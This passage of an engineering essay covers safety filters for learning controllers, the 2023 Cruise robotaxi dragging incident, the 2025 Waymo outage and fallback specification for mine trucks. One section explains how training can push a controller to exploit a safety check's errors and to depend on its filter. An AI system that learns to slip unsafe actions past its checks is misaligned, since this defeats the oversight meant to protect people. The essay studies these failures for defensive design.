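Engineers can still operate safely. They can rule out one of the states in advance, for example by closing the road when it rains. They can permit only actions that are safe in both states, which for the truck means assuming wet brakes all year. Or they can hand over to the fallback whenever no action is safe in both, much as Bingham Canyon's engineers clear the area when they lose the radar. All of these reduce output, and engineers can use the theorem to estimate what a better sensor would be worth.

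### What a filter hides during training

Engineers often leave a safety filter on while a controller learns, so that the controller doesn't crash the machine by trial and error. The filter also changes what the controller learns.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, analyse a problem they call *action aliasing*. When the truck's filter permits at most 2.5 metres per second squared, it cuts proposals of 3, 5 and 8 to 2.5. The truck moves the same way each time and the controller receives the same reward, so the controller cannot learn from training that 8 was a much worse proposal than 3.

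The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. It helped in most of Markgraf and colleagues' tests, especially when the controller had to balance a pendulum or a drone, because safe behaviour in those tasks is also good behaviour. It was less useful in a navigation task where the best route runs close to obstacles. The best action for that task usually lay outside the permitted set, and controllers trained with the improved methods settled on the set's boundary.

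A controller that operates at the limit of what the safety check allows is safe if that limit is set correctly, but its only margin is the one the engineers built in. If the safety check assumes a dry road, a human truck driver who normally brakes early might never have a problem, but a controller that has learned to brake at the last permitted moment will have one on the first wet day.

Training can also steer a controller towards the check's errors. Suppose there are 100 fast but unsafe actions in some situation, and the check always refuses 95 of them and always passes the other 5. A controller that picks among them at random gets an unsafe action through 5% of the time. If training rewards speed and penalises refusals, the controller learns to avoid the 95 and keep the 5, so every unsafe action it proposes then passes, even though the check hasn't changed. Wan and colleagues' measure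 would have exposed the flaw from the start, because the permitted set in that situation always contains an unsafe action.

### Taking the filter away

If a controller has learned to depend on its filter, it should do worse when engineers switch the filter off. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents to test this, among other things, and concluded that agents "sometimes" become dependent. In a two-dimensional simulation of spacecraft docking, one group of agents trained with a filter docked successfully in 92% of tests with the filter on and 34% with it off. For agents trained with a small penalty for each intervention, the figures were 73% and 46%. In a three-dimensional version, penalised agents did equally well with the filter on or off. The outcome also varied between agents that differed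 only in their random starting point, so an engineer can't assume that a training method that avoided dependence once will do so again.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, compared the ingredients separately. Their simulated robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls, on 1,000 random courses:

| Training method | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
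|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

A controller trained with only the filter did worse without it than a controller with no safety training. Nearly all of the improvement with the filter off came from the penalty. The filter mainly prevented collisions during training and sped up learning, although it helped a little when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's motion (91.7% against 87.6% for the penalty alone). They used both the penalty and the filter to train a humanoid robot, which then climbed real stairs and avoided obstacles without a filter.

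The combined method works less well when several robots share a space. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) simulated three robots crossing paths among four obstacles. After standard training with a filter and no penalty, the robots collided in 98.3% of episodes once the filter was off. Yang and colleagues' method had collisions in 5% to 44% of episodes in tests with several robots that could sense only their surroundings.

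Gadipudi and colleagues attribute the failures partly to action aliasing and partly to missing data. An effective filter keeps the robots out of near-collisions, so the controller never learns what to do in one. Salamon and Munro could fit their pillar formula only because some pillars had collapsed, and a perfect filter prevents the equivalent cases from entering the data.

To remedy this, the researchers train the controller only on the actions that the robots actually carried out, after the filter's corrections. That change alone cut collisions from 98.3% of episodes to 8%. They also train the controller to imitate the filter's responses to artificially generated near-collisions, so no robot has to enter these situations.

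With both parts, robots that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 300 episodes in each of six settings. That supports an average collision rate below about 1% in each setting. Small drones trained this way also reached their goals without contact in 17 of 18 real flights.

Safety declined as conditions moved away from those in training. When Gadipudi and colleagues simulated 16 robots instead of 3, robots collided in 7% of episodes on a course where they all had to cross in the middle. The bound they prove has the same limitation, because it holds only if the artificial near-collisions cover the situations the robots will actually meet.

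They removed the filter because it needs the position and intended action of every robot, and for 20 robots its calculation takes a third of each control period. A single truck doesn't have this problem, so there is less reason to remove the filter.

### Keeping the filter

If the filter stays on permanently, the controller's dependence on it may be acceptable. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) proves that training and operating with the same *perfect* filter does not reduce final performance. A perfect filter changes an action only if that action might take the machine out of the largest possible recoverable set. The best safe controller never proposes such an action, so the filter would not change its actions, and training can still find that controller.

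Real filters are imperfect. In Oh and colleagues' simulated driving tests, one filter simulated each proposed action followed by the fallback, and accepted the action only if the car came safely to a stop. With this filter, there were no violations during training. A second filter relied on a neural network's estimate of safety, and some violations occurred, though fewer than with the unfiltered training methods. The experiment doesn't show whether the controller had learned to exploit the network's errors or encountered them by chance.

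Adding a filter only after training can work badly. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, trained four-legged robots for a game in which one robot tries to reach a line and another tries to stop it. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers trained four sets of controllers by other methods and then added the filter. Three of the four became safer, but three also won less often. One set's win rate fell from 68% to 46% with no gain in safety. These controllers kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter kept interrupting them. *FAITH* (2026) similarly reports that a controller not trained through the filter did not adapt to it, earned less reward and tended to propose more unsafe actions.

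Controllers trained with the filter won 78% of their games, the highest share, but still violated a safety rule in 12% of their games. Wu and colleagues had trained the filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail, so the test is demanding, but 12% is far too high for a machine that works near people.

A controller can also rely so heavily on its fallback that it contributes little itself. Haroon and colleagues normally let their controller choose both the torque on the balancing rod and how long to hold that torque. When they fixed the holding time and let it learn only the torque, the fallback took over in 81% of steps and was mostly responsible for keeping the rod up.

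Engineers can detect this dependence by testing the controller in simulation with the filter off. The controller that Yang and colleagues trained with only a filter fails on 61% of courses without the filter and 1.2% with it. Counting that controller as a separate layer of protection would be a mistake, because it would probably fail too if the filter lost power, as Auto GCAS did on the F-16 in South Korea.

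## Robotaxis: when stopping is not the safe state

Every handover rule described so far assumes that a machine is safer once its fallback has control. The cart and the haul truck fall back to stopping, which keeps them from driving into anything. But other vehicles can still hit a stopped machine, it can block an ambulance, and somebody may be lying underneath it. Robotaxis carry passengers on public roads with nobody at the wheel. In San Francisco in October 2023, one that had stopped moved off again when it should have stayed where it was, and in December 2025 many failed to move when they should have.

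### The minimal risk condition

An automated vehicle that can't complete its trip should reach what engineers call a *minimal risk condition*. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss. A vehicle may need it because a part has broken, the driving software has failed, or the vehicle has left the conditions its designers built it for.

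The name "minimal risk condition" is misleading because, as *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out, the risk need not be minimal in any objective sense. The definition in SAE J3016, the industry's standard vocabulary for automated driving, requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and safety is explicitly outside the standard's scope. Stanford CIS (2022), the website of a law-school research centre, describes the condition as basically where a vehicle stops and what it does while stopped. On that reading, a car stopped in the middle of an intersection with its hazard lights flashing could qualify.

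In practice companies define several kinds of stop. Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary whose car was involved in the 2023 collision, ranked them by how much driving ability the car had left:

| Degraded state | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless hidden fault | Works until the end of the shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip under stricter limits and returns to the depot |
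| 3 | A fault that puts its driving at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually on the backup system, steering clear of places like intersections |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

Each step down the table requires less of the car and leaves it in a worse place. This order makes sense for faults inside the car. But on 2 October 2023, the car had no such fault when the collision happened. It could pull over, but doing so was the wrong response.

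### The collision of 2 October 2023

At about half past nine that evening, a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal paused in the road. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of the robotaxi. Cruise (2024) later published an analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which gives the sequence in fractions of a second:

| Time from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
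|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 s | She lands about 6.5 metres ahead of the robotaxi |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer away |
| 0 s | It hits her at 30 km/h |
| 1.78 s | It stops, with her underneath |
| 1.83 s | It moves off again to pull over |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between its wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 s | It comes to rest after dragging her about 6 metres |

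To miss her completely, the car would have had to command braking at the moment she landed, so it had almost no margin for avoiding the impact. The fallback caused the dragging, which was a separate failure.

After a collision, Cruise's software could keep the car where it was or pull it over out of traffic. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the federal road-safety regulator, the choice depended on what the car had hit, which part of the car made contact, and how severe the impact seemed. Just before the impact, the car's lidars (laser scanners that help it track objects) had only the pedestrian's raised leg in view, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact, for which the rule was to pull over.

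Even then the car should not have moved, because it was already in the outermost lane, where the rule would have sent it. But the car's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept it as a place to stop. If the car had located the impact correctly or its map had been right, it would probably have stayed where it was. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

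The collision software treated everything that wasn't a vehicle as a pedestrian, so it didn't matter that the car had lost track of what it had hit. The designers made no similar allowance for uncertainty about the location of the impact, and the software acted on a single estimate from poor tracking data. Wan and colleagues' rule permits only actions that are safe in every state the machine might be in. It would have kept the car still if the designers had counted "under the car" as a place a pedestrian could be.

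A much cruder check, which had no information about the pedestrian, ended the dragging. Her body resisted the car's motion, so one rear wheel turned out of step with the others, and the mismatch put the car into a degraded state that required it to stop. Koopman notes that without this check, the car might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

Remote operators were connected within about five seconds of the impact, slightly too late to help. By then the car was already pulling over, because it had stood still for only a twentieth of a second. According to interview notes, one operator saw the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet. Koopman argues that after any collision a car should wait briefly for remote assistance, and should not move until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath.

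### What Cruise changed

Cruise recalled the collision software on all 950 of its driverless systems and reported that, with the update, the car would have remained stationary. Cruise did not explain in the recall report how the new rule handles uncertainty about where the impact occurred, the detail an outside engineer would most want to know.

Cruise also estimated that the flaw could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision in 5 million miles is between 5% and 39%, so a clean record up to that evening would have been weak evidence that the fallback was safe. A fleet with the same flaw would have, on average, between one and ten such collisions in 100 million miles.

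The California DMV (2023), which licenses driverless cars, suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. It found that pulling over had increased the risk of further injury, and that Cruise had not disclosed the manoeuvre at their meeting the day after the collision. Cruise's own investigators concluded that staff had played or tried to play the full video, hampered by internet problems, but had not pointed out the dragging. On either account, the regulator began its assessment without the most important evidence about the fallback, much as MSHA did at Crandall Canyon.

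Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed the car to pull over so promptly because of criticism of incidents like the one in August 2023, when a long line of its stalled cars clogged streets in San Francisco's North Beach. If so, the company tried to make its fallback less of a nuisance, as the developers of Auto GCAS did, but made it dangerous in a situation that nobody had planned for.

### The power cut of December 2025

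On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that up to 130,000 customers lost power and that robotaxis operated by Alphabet's Waymo stopped mid-ride across the city.

The cars had a rule to treat dark signals as four-way stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also request a "confirmation check" before it goes. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in streets that were already congested. The fleet still crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

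Waymo eventually paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. In its account, Waymo does not say how many cars stalled or how long they blocked roads. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that normal service had resumed by Sunday evening, but individual cars may have blocked roads for much less time than the service was disrupted.

### Five hundred cars waiting for ten people

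A small model shows how quickly this kind of fallback can collapse. Suppose a fleet has 600 cars, and each sends one request an hour on an ordinary day, or about 10 a minute across the fleet. Ten operators who each take 30 seconds per request can answer 20 a minute, so the factor of safety is 2. About five cars are waiting at any moment.

In a power cut, each car meets dark signals constantly and sends a new request after every five minutes of driving. If nobody had to wait, the fleet would send 120 requests a minute, six times what the operators can handle. The queue then grows until enough cars are standing still to hold the requests down to 20 a minute. In that state

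waiting time = cars / requests answered per minute − driving time between requests

which is 600/20 − 5, or 25 minutes. About 500 of the 600 cars are stationary. Most of this happens within the first quarter of an hour.

The length of the wait also affects whether stopping is safer. Suppose crossing a dark intersection without confirmation carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a crash, and standing in the road for 30 seconds carries a 1 in a million chance. Waiting 30 seconds for an answer is then ten times safer than going. If the risk of standing still grows in proportion to time, the two risks are equal after five minutes, and a 25-minute wait is five times as dangerous as going. The fallback becomes the worse option here only because other cars are using it too, which makes the wait longer.

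An engineer who tested one car at a time would never find this, because each car at a dark signal would stop, send its request and get an answer in half a minute. The ordinary factor of 2 is no better a guide, because it comes from days when cars need help for unrelated reasons, and in the power cut they all needed it at once for the same reason.

Stalled cars can also make things worse for each other, just as a crushed coal pillar shifts its load onto its neighbours. Stanford CIS observes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets could require releasing particular cars first. Answering requests in the order they arrive would then waste effort on cars that are still blocked. It attributes the difficulty to treating each vehicle as independent when it is part of a larger system.

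Waymo's main remedy is to give its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". It has also promised better emergency procedures and further training for first responders. In the model, cutting requests to one per car every half hour would reduce demand to exactly what ten operators can handle. Without that cut, 60 operators would be needed. Reducing demand is cheaper than hiring more operators, but it removes some of the human checks. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging evidence that the cars can manage, although Waymo doesn't report how many of them a person confirmed.

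Koopman, who would prefer more human help, argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early. He says a person in each car could have prevented the dragging and would probably have avoided or eased many of the mass strandings. A driver in every car is an expensive fallback, but its capacity grows with the fleet. A remote help desk also depends on a communications link, which an earthquake could cut along with the power, just when fire engines need clear roads. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman said regulators should now require proof that robotaxis would handle an earthquake properly.

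### What the new rules count as a failure

The industry has begun to distinguish between kinds of stop. Nine days before the power cut, an industry group published SAE International's *AVSC Information Report on Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicle (ADS-DV) Stopped Conditions* (2025), a taxonomy of the ways a driverless vehicle can be stopped.

In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The drafts relied more on safety cases and on monitoring vehicles in service than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). The drafts also used the term *mitigated risk condition*, which is more accurate than *minimal risk condition*.

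In-service monitoring depends on which events companies must report. One item on the draft list was a vehicle's failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needed one. SAE proposed revising that item in April 2026 because, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the draft did not require a report when a vehicle reached the condition in an unsafe place or when conflicts occurred in the process. Negotiators were still amending the fallback requirements between April and June, so the final regulation may differ.

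Under a rule like that, a regulator could record an evening of blocked intersections as a series of successful stops. The Cruise car also eventually reached a stable stop. Its collision would presumably still be reportable because it injured someone, but not as a failure of the fallback.

### Specifying the fallback

Suppose a mine like Bingham Canyon ran 30 driverless haul trucks on the only road to the bottom of its pit, and each truck's fallback was to stop and wait for a crew. If the trucks lost their radio network while the movement of the slope above the road was accelerating, all 30 would stop on the evacuation route. A single crew that needed 20 minutes to move each truck would take ten hours to clear the road. Bingham Canyon's plan for the Jordan Slide relied on emptying the lower pit in less than three hours, so a delay that long would trap people even if the handover rule were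 flawless.

The specification for such a fallback should therefore state where and when it is valid. Stopping may be acceptable on most of the road but not below a moving slope, and pulling onto the shoulder only if nobody is near the wheels. If the sensors can't confirm a condition, the truck should treat it as unmet. This may rule out every option at some spots, and it is better to discover that while writing the specification, when the mine can still change the road.

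The specification should also state how many stopped trucks the crews must be able to clear. Multiplying each truck's failure rate by the number of trucks would give far too low a figure, because the trucks share a radio network, a map, a software version and the weather. The engineers should work out how many trucks a problem with any one of these would stop, and compare that with how many the crews can move in the time available. Here, all 30 trucks would stop, and clearing them within three hours would take four crews.

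The mine also has to decide what happens if the fallback fails. A truck that has waited ten minutes without an answer might creep to the next lay-by using only its own sensors. As with Cruise's wheel-speed check, this second fallback is most useful if it doesn't depend on whatever made the first one fail. But it too will work only under certain conditions, as will any fallback added after it, so the last safeguard should work even if no truck moves at all. That might mean building a second road or keeping people out of the lower pit while the slope is accelerating.
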